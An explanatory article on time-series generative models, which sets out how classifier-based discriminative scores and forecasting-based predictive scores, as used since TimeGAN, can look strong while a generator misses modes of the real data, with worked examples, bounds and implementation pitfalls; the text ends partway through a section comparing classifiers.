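# Why classifier-based and prediction-based scores can look strong while a generative model covers only part of the data

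## What does it mean for a generative model to cover only part of the data?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples and produces new ones of the same kind. The examples may be images, sentences or time series. A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered by time, such as a share price, a heart rate or the power that a refrigerator draws. People use generated data when real data are scarce, expensive or private, and power records of individual household appliances are all three. Guo, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2025), in *Cluster Aggregated GAN (CAG)*, note that collecting these records takes dedicated hardware, long deployments and labelling by hand, and that privacy concerns restrict sharing them.

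Generated data are useful only to the extent that they resemble real data, and time series researchers usually measure this resemblance with two scores. The *discriminative score* measures how well a classifier can tell real series from generated ones. The *predictive score* measures how well a forecaster trained on generated series predicts real ones. Both scores can look strong even when the generator leaves out whole groups of the real data.

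Suppose the real data are samples from a probability distribution P, the *real distribution*. An evaluator can't observe P directly and has only a finite set of samples from it. The model's outputs follow a distribution Q, the *generated distribution*, which the evaluator also sees only through samples, but can sample as many times as needed. Ideally, Q = P. The model would then produce new examples rather than copies of its training data, and each kind of example would appear as often as it does under P.

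A *mode* is a distinct group or regime within the real data. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each of the ten digits is naturally a mode. In the appliance records of Guo and colleagues, the modes are operating states. A coffee maker, for example, has one dominant cycle and several less frequent ones for warm-up, standby or interruption by a user.

Unlike digits, most time series have no labels. Abbahaddou and Aboussalah (2024), in *Grassmannian Geometry Meets Dynamic Mode Decomposition in DMD-GEN*, point out that a real series often shows several patterns at once, such as a long trend with shorter fluctuations on top, and that it is hard to say where one pattern starts and another stops. They add that people are worse at spotting a missing kind of series than a missing kind of picture, and give this as a reason why the problem has had little study outside images. Their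 solution is to redefine a mode as one of the dominant dynamic patterns that a linear approximation extracts from a single series. That is reasonable to measure, but it differs from the coverage that matters for the two scores, which concerns groups of series.

### Poor samples, missing modes and rare modes

A generator can produce poor samples, such as smudged digits or a power trace that no appliance would produce. It can also produce excellent samples but none from some modes of the data. Or it can produce samples from every mode, but far too few from some of them.

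Poor samples are a failure of *fidelity*, which *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem et al., 2020) defines as the degree to which generated samples resemble real ones. Missing and rare modes are failures of *diversity*, which the paper describes as whether the samples cover the full variability of the real data. An experiment in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) lowers diversity without lowering fidelity. It starts with 1,000 generated images of each digit, deletes each image of the digits 1 to 9 with a fixed probability, and replaces the deleted images with new images of 0. With a deletion probability of one half, the set contains on average 5,500 zeros and 500 of every other digit. With a probability of 1, it contains 10,000 zeros and nothing else. Someone judging the images one at a time would find no change in quality at any deletion probability,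 because the zeros are as good as before.

The same experiment goes from rare modes to missing ones, which are also distinct cases. Naeem and colleagues test their measures on both. In one series of trials they remove modes one after another, and in the other they make all the unwanted modes steadily rarer together while keeping them present. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, use the same two tests on a mixture of ten modes, nine of which eventually disappear.

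Generators also under-represent modes outside such tests. Current image generators have a setting called classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt by pushing each step of generation beyond what the prompted model alone would do. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two modes, such as a subject facing left or right. As they increased the guidance, one mode became more common and the other rarer, but some diversity remained even at high settings. For time series, Guo and colleagues describe a similar bias in generators that learn all of an appliance's states together. The dominant pattern takes up most of the model's capacity, so infrequent states are under-represented. In their tests, some models produced a single waveform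 for a refrigerator or a water cooler, whatever state the appliance was supposed to be in.

Whether a rare mode counts as covered depends on how one defines coverage. One common definition, which *CADMA* (2026) calls recall, is the probability that a real sample lies in the *support* of Q, roughly the region where Q can produce samples. By that definition, a mode is fully covered even if the generator produces it only once in a million samples. A stricter definition counts only the probability that P and Q share. *CADMA* describes a test with seven equal modes, in which samples gradually move out of six modes and into the seventh. All seven modes are present until the end, so the support hardly changes, but the test's reference value for coverage falls linearly from 1 to 1/7. The stricter definition seems better for anyone who plans to use the data, since a mode with only three samples is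 not very useful.

The terminology in this field is inconsistent. *CADMA* uses "mode dropping" to mean too few generated samples in a region that the generator does reach, and "mode collapse" to mean too many, and it notes in a footnote that other papers use the terms differently. In the plainest usage, which is the one to keep in mind, *mode dropping* means producing nothing, or far too little, from one or more modes. "Mode collapse" is an older and looser name for the same problem.

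Partial coverage became a familiar problem through generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains one neural network, the generator, against another, the discriminator, which tries to tell the generator's output from real data. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) contrasts this with the traditional method, maximum likelihood, which adjusts a model to make the joint probability of the training examples as high as possible. Because that probability is a product over all the training examples, a very low value for any one of them greatly lowers the whole product, so maximum likelihood heavily penalizes a model for dropping a mode. GAN training has no such penalty. Looking through the output does little to reveal what is missing, because nobody can remember an entire training set.

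### A formal definition

In *PacGAN*, Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) noted that "mode collapse" had come to refer to two separate things. They give the example of a model trained on animal pictures that include lizards. In one sense of the term, the model never generates a lizard. In the other, two very different random inputs produce the same picture of a lizard. Either can happen without the other, and researchers seldom said which they meant. Lin and colleagues use only the first sense, because they think two models with the same output distribution should count as equally good, however each turns random inputs into pictures.

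They then had to say what a missing mode is without saying what a mode is, since no standard way exists to carve up a high-dimensional space into modes. They did it by allowing any set of outcomes whatever. P and Q exhibit *(ε, δ)-mode collapse*, for some 0 ≤ ε < δ ≤ 1, if there is a set S with

P(S) ≥ δ and Q(S) ≤ ε.

This means that some part of the data makes up at least a share δ of the real distribution P and at most a share ε of the generator's distribution Q. The collapse is worse when δ is larger and ε is smaller, and with ε = 0 the generator misses that part entirely. The reverse case, a set S with Q(S) ≥ δ and P(S) ≤ ε, is called *mode augmentation*. The two occur together because any probability the generator leaves out of one part of the data must be added elsewhere.

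Because S can be any set, the definition holds for some ε and δ whenever P and Q differ at all, since some set is then less probable under Q than under P. A claim of mode collapse in this sense is therefore informative only if it specifies ε and δ. S also need not correspond to a group that a person would recognise. *Entropy-Controlled Flow Matching* (2026) instead fixes the regions in advance, each with its proper share of the real data. It can then distinguish *hard collapse*, where a region's probability falls to zero as the model moves towards its target, from *soft collapse*, where the probability stays below a set fraction of the proper share for some length of time. If the regions are chosen sensibly, this makes it possible to identify the missing mode.

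A related quantity sums up the whole difference between P and Q in one number. The *total variation distance*, TV for short, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set:

TV(P, Q) = the maximum over all sets S of P(S) − Q(S).

Strictly, TV is a supremum. Taking the absolute value of the difference would not change it, because if one distribution gives a set more probability than the other does, it gives everything outside that set less probability by the same amount. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If a pair of distributions exhibits (ε, δ)-mode collapse, its TV is at least δ − ε.

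A given TV does not determine what kind of difference lies behind it, as Lin and colleagues show with a small example. Let P be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. One generator is uniform on the interval from 0.2 to 1, so it misses the bottom fifth of the data. Another covers the whole interval, but with density 0.6 on the lower half and 1.4 on the upper half. Both are at a TV of exactly 0.2 from P. Among sets that hold 20% of the real data, the smallest possible share of generated data is 0% for the first generator and 12% for the second. The two generators are therefore far apart under the (ε, δ) definition even though they have the same TV from P.

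### An example with known coverage

With real data, the true coverage is almost never known, so it is hard to tell whether a good score is justified. A made-up example avoids this problem. In this example, each real sample is a window of 24 time steps that follows a random walk, where each value equals the previous one plus a random step with a standard deviation of 0.01. Of these windows, 80% start near 0.7 and 20% start near 0.3.

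These are two well-separated modes. The starting levels are 0.4 apart, while the random steps over a whole window add up to a drift with a standard deviation of about 0.05 (0.01 times the square root of the number of steps), so a window from one group will almost never reach the levels of the other.

Suppose the generator reproduces the high group perfectly and never produces the low one. Every window it makes has the right starting level and the right steps for the high group. Let S be the set of windows that start near 0.3. Then P(S) = 0.2 and Q(S) = 0, which is (0, 0.2)-mode collapse. TV is also 0.2. No other set can give a larger gap between P and Q, because the generator produces all windows outside S too often, and adding any of them to S would narrow the gap.

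*Coverage*, written c, is the share of the real distribution that the generator reproduces. Here c = 0.8. When a generator reproduces one part of the data exactly and misses the rest entirely, the definition by support and the stricter definition by common probability give the same c, and TV equals 1 − c. The two definitions would disagree if the generator made a few low windows. If 5% of its output came from the low group, coverage would be 1 by support and 0.85 by common probability.

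This gap is easy to find if someone checks the average starting level, which is 0.62 in the real data and 0.70 in the generated data. Real data may have dozens of modes that nobody has listed, though, and a model can miss one without shifting any average that people compute.

### Three qualities and two numbers

TimeGAN, a GAN for time series, did much to establish the practice of judging generated time series with a classifier and a forecaster. In *Time-series Generative Adversarial Networks*, Yoon, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2019) wanted generated data to have three qualities: *diversity* (samples should be spread to cover the real data), *fidelity* (samples should be indistinguishable from real ones), and *usefulness* (samples should serve as well as real data for the same predictive purposes).

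So coverage was first on the list from the start, but only fidelity and usefulness were measured with numbers, using the discriminative score and the predictive score respectively. For diversity, Yoon and colleagues plotted each dataset in two dimensions, using methods called PCA and t-SNE, and described the result as a "qualitative assessment". On a dataset of stock prices, they reported a discriminative score of 0.102 for TimeGAN against 0.196 for the next-best method, with error margins. On diversity, they reported only that the real and generated points in the plot were "almost perfectly in sync". The random-walk generator above falls short in diversity, the criterion that had no score.

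Researchers still usually check coverage with plots rather than scores. A survey of industrial time series, *AIGC for Industrial Time Series* (2024), lists t-SNE and PCA plots, together with plots of summary statistics, as the way to check that generated data cover the original distribution and avoid mode collapse. *TIMED* (2025) describes the classifier-based and prediction-based scores, along with t-SNE and PCA plots, as standard. Guo and colleagues, among others, do measure coverage with a number. *Closing the Loop* (2026) adds two more scores to the standard pair, one for the similarity of learned representations and one for the correlations between variables. It ranks the competing methods by these four scores and uses the plots only as a quick check for visible failures.

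## How are the discriminative and predictive scores computed?

Each score comes from a small neural network, called a *post-hoc model*, that the evaluator trains after the generator is finished, only to compute the score. The only thing it needs from the generator is samples, so the same procedure works for a GAN or any other kind of generative model. For time series, the post-hoc model is usually a recurrent network, which processes a series one step at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier steps in a list of numbers called the hidden state. The two common designs are the LSTM and the simpler GRU.

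### The discriminative score

The procedure is ordinary supervised classification:

1. Take the real windows and generate an equal number of new ones.
2. Label every real window 1 and every generated window 0.
3. Set aside part of both groups as a test set.
4. Train a recurrent classifier on the rest. Its input is a whole window, and its output is the probability that the window is real.
5. Apply the classifier to the test set, counting any output above 0.5 as "real".
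6. Compute the accuracy a, the share of test windows that the classifier labels correctly.
7. Compute the score: discriminative score = |a − 0.5|.
8. Repeat with freshly trained classifiers and average the results.

In step 3, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series as Language*, keep 80% of both groups for training and 20% for testing.

Because there are equal numbers of real and generated windows, a classifier that has learned nothing is right about half the time, which gives a = 0.5 and a score of 0. A classifier that makes no mistakes has a = 1 and a score of 0.5. If there were twice as many generated windows as real ones, a classifier that labelled everything "generated" would reach an accuracy of 2/3 and a score of 0.17 without learning anything about the data.

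Yoon and colleagues mark lower discriminative scores as better, and their results only make sense if the scores are distances from 0.5. They describe the score as the classification error on the test set, but a low error would mean that the classifier easily recognises generated samples, so lower scores would be worse. Later papers include the distance formula.

Even a perfect generator, with Q identical to P, would usually score above 0, because the measured accuracy would vary around 0.5 by chance and the absolute value makes every deviation positive. With m independent test windows, its average score would be about 0.4/√m. Stocks, a common benchmark of daily Google share prices, yields 3,661 windows of 24 days. Testing on 20% of them and an equal number of generated windows makes m about 1,460, so a perfect generator would average about 0.01. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their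 days, so they are far from independent, and the real uncertainty is probably larger. *Wavelet Flow Matching for Time Series* (Poinsignon, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on Stocks of 0.005 for one model and 0.008 for another, with windows of 32 days, a difference too small to show which generator is better.

The discriminative score is based on the two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of samples could have come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2017), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, studied a version that trains a classifier to separate the two sets and uses its held-out accuracy as the test statistic. If the distributions are the same, the accuracy should be close to one half, and the number of test samples determines how close. The discriminative score uses the accuracy without the significance test, so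 it has no threshold at which a generator passes.

### The predictive score

The predictive score replaces the classifier with a forecaster:

1. Generate a set of windows.
2. Train a recurrent forecaster on the generated windows only. At each time step, it forecasts the next step from the window so far.
3. Apply the trained forecaster, without further training, to the real windows.
4. At each step, take the absolute difference between the forecast and the real next value.
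5. Average these differences over all steps and all real windows.
6. Repeat with freshly trained forecasters and average the results.

The result of step 5 is the mean absolute error, or MAE:

predictive score = 1/(N(T − 1)) × the sum over n and t of |xₙ,ₜ₊₁ − f(xₙ,₁, …, xₙ,ₜ)|

Here N is the number of real windows, T is their length, xₙ,ₜ is the value of window n at step t, f is the forecaster, and t runs from 1 to T − 1. If the forecaster predicts several features, the average also runs over them. For discrete event data, Yoon and colleagues replace the difference with 1 minus the probability that the forecaster assigned to the event that occurred.

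The lowest possible predictive score is 0, but real series are partly unpredictable, so even an ideal generator will normally score higher. In the random-walk example, the best forecast of the next value is the current value. Its average error is about 0.008, which is the average size of a random step when the steps have a standard deviation of 0.01. A score of 0.008 is therefore the best achievable in that example, but it could be good or bad on other data.

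The predictive score needs a baseline. Yoon and colleagues include a row called "Original", which gives the error of a forecaster trained on real data. On Stocks, the baseline is 0.036 and TimeGAN scores 0.038. On Energy, a set of measurements from a house, the baseline is 0.250 and TimeGAN scores 0.273. Without the baselines, TimeGAN would seem to do about seven times worse on Energy than on Stocks. The baseline is an estimate, so a generator can score slightly below it. On simulated sine waves, TimeGAN scores 0.093 against a baseline of 0.094, a difference well within the margin of error.

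Some software reports the score relative to the baseline. In SDV, a library for synthetic data, a score of 1.0 means a model trained on synthetic data does as well as one trained on real data, and 0.8 means it does 80% as well.

Yoon and colleagues took this approach, called *train on synthetic, test on real* (TSTR), from earlier work, including a 2017 paper by Esteban, Hyland and Rätsch on generating medical time series. The reverse is called *train on real, test on synthetic* (TRTS). Esteban and colleagues used a classifier as their post-hoc model, so the generated series needed labels. Yoon and colleagues used forecasting instead, which needs no labels because each series already contains the values to be predicted. They also expected TimeGAN to excel at forecasting, since part of its training directly rewards accurate next-step transitions.

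### Which feature does the forecaster predict?

The TimeGAN paper describes two-layer LSTMs for both scores and a forecaster that predicts all the features at the next step. In the published code, however, the forecaster predicts only the last feature, according to the README of Yoon, Jarrett and van der Schaar's *Codebase for "Time-series Generative Adversarial Networks (TimeGAN)"*.

Two adaptations of this code show the details: *TimeGAN_PytorchRebuild*, which computes both scores, and a forecaster by Zhiwei Zhang in *predictive_metrics.py*. Both train a single-layer GRU forecaster, with half as many hidden units as the data have features, for 5,000 steps on batches of 128 generated windows. The classifier in *TimeGAN_PytorchRebuild* has the same design and trains for 2,000 steps. For Stocks, which has six features, the classifier has only three hidden units and 103 adjustable parameters,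 while the generator of Poinsignon and colleagues has about 9.8 million.

In both adaptations, the forecaster takes every feature except the last as input and predicts the last feature one step later, so its input never includes that feature's past values. A comment in *TimeGAN_PytorchRebuild* calls this a puzzle.

The simulated sine waves come in groups of five with independent frequencies and phases, so the first four contain no information about the fifth. A forecaster that predicts the fifth wave from the first four can therefore learn little more than the fifth wave's average value at each time step.

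Poinsignon and colleagues point out that two of the 28 features in Energy are random numbers, which the dataset's creators added as a control. They are the last two columns of the original dataset, so if the column order is unchanged, the forecaster's target is pure noise. Once the code has rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, the best forecast is always 0.5, with an average error of 0.25. The published scores fit this explanation very well. Yoon and colleagues report a baseline of 0.250. With windows of 32 steps, five of the six models that Poinsignon and colleagues compare have predictive scores of 0.250 or 0.251 on Energy, although their discriminative scores range from 0.094 to 0.366. The predictive score on Energy seems to measure little more than whether the generated noise is centred on the right value.

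The code also can't handle series with a single feature, because removing the last feature leaves the forecaster with no input. In the random-walk example, the forecaster therefore has to receive the series' own past, as in the numbered procedure above.

### Why scores from different implementations are not comparable

Later papers keep the names of the two scores but often change the procedure behind them.

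| Version | Post-hoc network | Training steps | What the forecaster predicts | Forecast measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, as described in the paper | two-layer LSTM | in a supplement | all features, next step | MAE |
| *TimeGAN_PytorchRebuild* | single-layer GRU, half as many units as features | 2,000 for the classifier, 5,000 for the forecaster | last feature, next step, from the other features | MAE |
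| Poinsignon and colleagues | the same, with at least two units | 2,000 and 5,000 | next step | MAE |
| Zhang and colleagues | recurrent network | up to 100,000, keeping the best checkpoint | last point of a window, from the previous 335 | R² |

Zhang and colleagues rewrote both scores because the original code depends on unmaintained software, and because they found that its training was often unstable and could fail to converge. They trained for longer, limited the size of each update, and kept the best version of the network from training. They also replaced the MAE with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared forecast errors to the squared deviations of the real values from their mean. A perfect forecaster has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the mean has an R² of 0. A higher R² is better, whereas a lower value was better for the original predictive score. The page *Evaluation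 metrics* uses the name "predictive score" for another task, in which a model forecasts the whole latter part of a series from the first part.

Published results show this instability. Poinsignon and colleagues computed each score five times on the same generated windows. For one model, trained on recordings of brain activity, the discriminative score was 0.246 with a standard deviation of 0.174. Only the training of the classifier and the random choice of windows could have caused this spread. In *Approximately Equivariant Recurrent Generative Models for Quasi-Periodic Time Series*, Fulek and Lange-Hegermann (2025) trained 15 classifiers for each score. For one model on data from an electric motor, they report 0.268 with a standard deviation of 0.214. The standard deviation can hardly exceed 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 0.5, so some of the classifiers must have separated real from generated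 data almost perfectly while others learned almost nothing.

Failed training affects the two scores in opposite directions. If the classifier fails to learn, its accuracy is near 0.5 and the discriminative score is near 0, the best possible. A forecaster that fails to learn makes large errors, which produce a bad predictive score. Training the classifier and forecaster for 100,000 steps instead of a few thousand would therefore tend to worsen discriminative scores and improve predictive scores, even if the generated data stayed the same.

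The amount of data matters too, because a classifier with more training examples can usually find smaller differences. Fulek and Lange-Hegermann used the same number of training samples in all their experiments for consistency. They note that the score is most informative when the models are not all at one end of the scale. Adjusting the test to spread the models out is sensible for ranking them, but it makes the absolute score depend partly on how hard the evaluator chose to make the test.

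Scaling can change the predictive score as well. MAE is in the units of the data, so doubling every value doubles the error. In *TimeGAN_PytorchRebuild*, the forecaster can only output numbers between 0 and 1. This suits data rescaled to that range, but the forecaster can't match the negative values in data standardised to a mean of zero.

Even a single repository can give different results at different times. In *Time Series Synthesis using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Dannenberg, Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce the TimeGAN results with the public code and at first got scores that looked random. The maintainers had mistakenly accepted an update after which all five of TimeGAN's networks stopped using the length of each series. Reversing the update brought the results close to the published ones. The fault was in the generator rather than in the scores, but anyone who used the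 faulty version as a baseline would have made their own model look better than it was.

A score copied from another paper is therefore a poor basis for comparison, even when the dataset and score name match. Poinsignon and colleagues avoided this problem by running all five competing models themselves on the same windows with the same evaluation code.

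## What does a good discriminative score show, and why can it hide missing data?

A discriminative score depends on how much the real distribution P and the generated distribution Q differ, and on how much of that difference the classifier finds. A generator that leaves out a large part of the data gets a fairly good score even with a perfect classifier, and its score is usually better still with a real one.

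### The best possible accuracy

Any classifier divides all possible windows into those it labels "real" and those it labels "generated". Let A be the set it labels "real". It is right about a real window with probability P(A), and right about a generated window with probability 1 − Q(A). Half of the test windows are real, so the expected accuracy is

a = ½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A)).

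The best classifier is the one that makes P(A) − Q(A) as large as possible, which it does by putting into A every window that is more probable under P than under Q. The largest possible value of P(A) − Q(A) is, by definition, the total variation distance, so

best accuracy = (1 + TV)/2.

The ideal discriminative score is therefore TV/2. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) calls this well-known result folklore. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) use it in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* to estimate TV from a classifier's error.

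A generator that reproduces a share c of the data perfectly and misses the rest has TV = 1 − c, so its ideal score is (1 − c)/2. In the random-walk example, c is 0.8. Out of 100 real windows, 80 start near 0.7 and 20 start near 0.3, while all 100 generated windows start near 0.7. The best classifier labels the windows near 0.3 "real", because the generator never makes any. It labels the windows near 0.7 "generated", because 100 of those 180 are. It is right about 20 real windows and all 100 generated ones, or 120 out of 200, so its accuracy is 0.60 and the score is 0.10.

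| Share of the data missing | Coverage (c) | Best accuracy | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.505 | 0.005 |

These scores are low partly because the scale ends at 0.5, so the score is only half the missing share, but mainly because the classifier classifies each window separately. Each generated window is flawless, so nothing in it shows that it was generated. The only clear evidence is the real windows from the missing group, and there are few of them if that group is small.

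With a perfect classifier, the score would limit how much of the real data could be missing. If the generator never produces a group that makes up a share δ of the real data, TV is at least δ and the ideal score is at least δ/2. An ideal score of 0.10 would therefore rule out a missing group larger than 20%. A measured score can't rule this out, because the trained classifier may fail to detect some differences between real and generated data.

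### What TimeGAN's scores allow

TimeGAN's score of 0.102 on Stocks was 48% below that of the next-best model, an improvement that Yoon and colleagues called statistically significant.

A score of 0.102 means an accuracy of about 0.60, almost exactly what a perfect classifier would achieve against a generator that misses a fifth of the data. The score is therefore compatible with TimeGAN missing a fifth of the data, but it isn't evidence that it did. TimeGAN could equally have got the same score by covering every kind of price history and getting some details of each slightly wrong.

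TimeGAN also had the best score on the other three datasets: 0.011 on the sine waves, 0.161 on a set of medical event sequences and 0.236 on Energy. If the classifier were perfect and nothing else were wrong with the generated data, doubling each score would give the share of the data that TimeGAN could have left out and still received that score. This share is about 2% for the sine waves, 32% for the medical events and 47% for Energy.

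A lower score also does not guarantee better coverage. A model that covers every group but gets details visibly wrong can score 0.20, while one that drops a fifth of the data and is otherwise perfect scores 0.10. Someone who needs the rare cases would be better off with the first model, despite its worse score.

Scores on Stocks have since fallen a long way. For 24-day windows, Poinsignon and colleagues report 0.083 for the Diffusion-TS model and between 0.009 and 0.018 for the best four of the six models they compare. If the classifier were perfect, a score of 0.009 would mean that at most about 2% of the data was missing. But a perfect generator would average about 0.01 on this dataset by chance, so these scores are close to the lowest the test can measure. Poinsignon and colleagues acknowledge that the standard metrics can saturate on some datasets.

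### Two generators with the same score

The score gives little information about the kind of error a generator makes. Lin and colleagues constructed two generators, one that misses the bottom fifth of the interval from 0 to 1 and one that covers the whole interval but has a density of only 0.6 in the lower half. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the real data, so both have an ideal score of 0.10.

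The best classifiers for the two generators make different mistakes:

- **Against the first generator**, the classifier labels everything below 0.2 "real". It is right about 20% of the real samples and 100% of the generated ones.
- **Against the second generator**, it labels the whole lower half "real". It is right about 50% of the real samples and 70% of the generated ones.

The average is 60% in both cases, but reporting the accuracy on real and generated samples separately would show a difference.

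The classifier's outputs contain even more information. An ideal classifier outputs 1 for any sample below 0.2 when tested against the first generator, because any such sample must be real. Its output never exceeds 1/(1 + 0.6) = 0.625 against the second. A group of real samples with outputs near 1 therefore suggests a missing mode, while many outputs slightly above 0.5 suggest uneven coverage. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend inspecting these outputs to find where two distributions differ. The discriminative score discards this information because it treats outputs of 0.51 and 1 alike.

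A ROC curve shows, as the threshold for "real" moves, what share of real samples a classifier recognises and what share of generated samples it mistakes for real. Lin and colleagues show that the curve of the best possible classifier contains the same information as the full set of (ε, δ) pairs for which mode collapse occurs. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to only one point on that curve. As another remedy, they train with a classifier that judges several samples together.

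### Any real classifier gives only a lower bound

A trained classifier can't have a higher expected accuracy than the best one. It follows that

TV ≥ 2a − 1,

where a is the trained classifier's expected accuracy. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves this for any classifier with a fixed rule, and Tao and colleagues derive the same bound. When accuracy is above one half, the right-hand side is twice the discriminative score. A score of 0.10 therefore means that TV is at least 0.2, apart from sampling error, but it sets no upper limit.

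Tao and colleagues also show that a trained classifier underestimates TV by exactly twice its excess error. If the best possible accuracy is 0.60 and the trained classifier reaches 0.55, the estimated TV is 0.1 instead of 0.2. An evaluator who read the score as the share of data missing would conclude that 10% was missing when the true figure was 20%.

Estimates of total variation (TV) distance tend to be least reliable when a generator is good, which is when they matter most. Tao and colleagues studied pairs of bell curves and found that TV is easier to estimate when the curves are far apart. If two distributions don't overlap at all, separating them can be trivial. A good generator's distribution is close to the real one by design, so the TV between them is harder to estimate.

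### Small test sets

When P and Q are identical, classifying each test window is effectively a coin toss. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the standard error of the resulting accuracy as 0.5/√m for m independent test windows. With 400 windows this is 0.025, which is also the score an ideal classifier would give a generator that misses 5% of the data.

A test set of 400 windows is ordinary. *GenTS* (2026), a benchmark library for time series generators, trains its classifier on 80% of the combined real and generated data and tests it on the other 20%. With 1,000 real windows and 1,000 generated ones, that 20% is 400 windows.

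Lopez-Paz and Oquab also provide a formula for the chance of detecting a difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + e, and a test wrongly reports a difference in 5% of cases where there is none, the chance of detection is approximately

Φ((e√m − 0.82)/√(¼ − e²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 400 test windows and a perfect classifier, the chance of detecting that 20% of the data are missing is 99%. For 10% missing it is 64%, and for 5% only 26%. An 80% chance of detecting a missing 5% would take about 2,500 test windows, and the same chance for a missing 1% would take about 62,000. With overlapping windows, the real requirement is probably higher.

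The evaluator can't simply move more windows into the test set, because the classifier needs them for training. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe a trade-off in which a more flexible classifier finds more complicated patterns but needs more training data, which leaves fewer samples for testing.

Small test sets are adequate when the difference is large. In one of Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments, a network with a single hidden layer of 20 units detected the difference between conference papers on Bayesian methods and papers on deep learning in every trial, with only 216 test examples. Across their experiments, they saw no significant gain from more flexible classifiers. Detection is difficult only when the difference is small, and a missing 5% of the data is small even if it contains the cases a user cares about most.

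### The absolute value

Because the score is an absolute value, even a perfect generator would average 0.02 on 400 test windows. A generator that misses 5% of the data would average about 0.029, even with a perfect classifier. Their ideal scores are 0 and 0.025, but taking the absolute value narrows the gap between their averages to 0.009, and any single score can easily be off by more than that.

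This error makes good generators look slightly worse than they are, while a weak classifier makes them look better. The two effects can partly cancel, but the score doesn't show by how much.

Averaging over several classifiers doesn't remove the bias if the evaluator takes the absolute value each time. Averaging the accuracies first and then subtracting 0.5 would let some of the chance deviations cancel and would keep the sign. With the absolute value, accuracies of 0.48 and 0.52 both produce a score of 0.02, but only the second could indicate that the classifier has learned something.

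### Short training

The 0.5 threshold makes partial coverage particularly easy to overlook. In the random-walk example, 80 of every 180 high windows are real, so the ideal classifier outputs 0.44 for each high window. Since 0.44 is below 0.5, the classifier labels them all "generated".

Suppose that training stops a little early and the network outputs 0.51 for high windows instead. It now labels every window "real", which is right for all the real windows and wrong for all the generated ones, so its accuracy is 0.5 and the score is 0, the best possible. This happens even if the network recognises with complete certainty every low window, the group missing from the generated data.

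In less extreme cases, the outputs for high windows scatter around 0.44 and some land above 0.5. If half of them do so at random, the score is 0.05 instead of 0.10. The ideal output for a window from the covered part is c/(1 + c), so it gets closer to the 0.5 threshold as coverage improves. With 5% of the data missing, it is 0.487, and an error of 0.013 can put a window on the wrong side of the threshold. A classifier trained for 2,000 steps on small batches may well not be that precise.

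### Limited capacity

More training and more data would eventually solve these problems if the network could represent the best classifier, but a small network may be unable to. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved how severe this limitation can be. They studied the discriminators used in training GANs, but their argument applies to any network with a limited number of parameters, including a post-hoc classifier.

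Take m samples from the real distribution and build a generator that only ever returns one of these m samples, chosen at random. Real time series can take infinitely many forms, so this generator leaves out practically everything. If the real distribution is continuous, TV is 1 and a perfect classifier would recognise almost every sample. Now consider all networks with p parameters. Arora and colleagues measure how far a network's average output on real data can differ from its average output on generated data. They prove that, with high probability, no network in the class achieves a difference larger than ε once m is at least about

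p/ε²,

up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

The proof has two steps. First, for any single network, the average output over m random samples is close to the average over the whole distribution, just as a large poll is close to the vote. But there are infinitely many networks, so the two averages could still be far apart for some of them. The second step rules this out by using the fact that networks with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal outputs, so a finite collection of representative networks can stand in for all of them. The size of this collection grows with p, and an m roughly proportional to p is enough to make the averages close for every network at once.

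Arora and colleagues point out that the argument still holds if the classifier can train on many more real samples, because the classifier is limited by its number of parameters. The classifier for Stocks in *TimeGAN_PytorchRebuild* has p = 103 parameters. For ε = 0.1, which corresponds to a score of about 0.05, p/ε² is about 10,000, while Stocks has 3,661 windows. This is only a rough indication of scale because the theorem doesn't specify the constant.

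Because the m samples are drawn at random from the real distribution, they will normally include every common mode in about the right proportion. The theorem therefore does not show that a classifier will overlook a missing fifth of the data. The samples do lack variety within the modes, and they miss any modes too rare to turn up in m draws. Missing rare modes can be a severe problem because, as Arora and colleagues note, the number of modes may grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. If a distribution had a million equally common modes, a generator that memorised 10,000 samples would miss at least 99% of them.

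It also shows only that this can happen, and trained generators might never behave this way. Arora and Zhang (2017) therefore proposed a test in a follow-up, *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*. The test is based on the birthday paradox, the fact that a fairly small group of people will probably include two with the same birthday. If a generator can produce N equally likely images, a batch of about √N will probably contain a duplicate. Frequent duplicates in batches of size s therefore suggest that the generator can produce only about s² distinct images. A few very common images could also cause duplicates, but that would be a failure of diversity too. Arora and colleagues cite this work as empirical confirmation that GAN training doesn't enforce diversity.

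### Different classifiers, different scores

The choice of classifier can matter more than the choice of generator. In *Generating Financial Time Series by Matching Random Convolutional Features*, Mueller, Zozoulenko and colleagues (2026) applied several classifiers to the same generated data and measured how far each one's accuracy was from 0.5. One was a GRU, as in the usual score. Two others were linear classifiers, one using signature features (a set of integrals that summarise the shape of a path) and the other using the outputs of a neural network with random weights.

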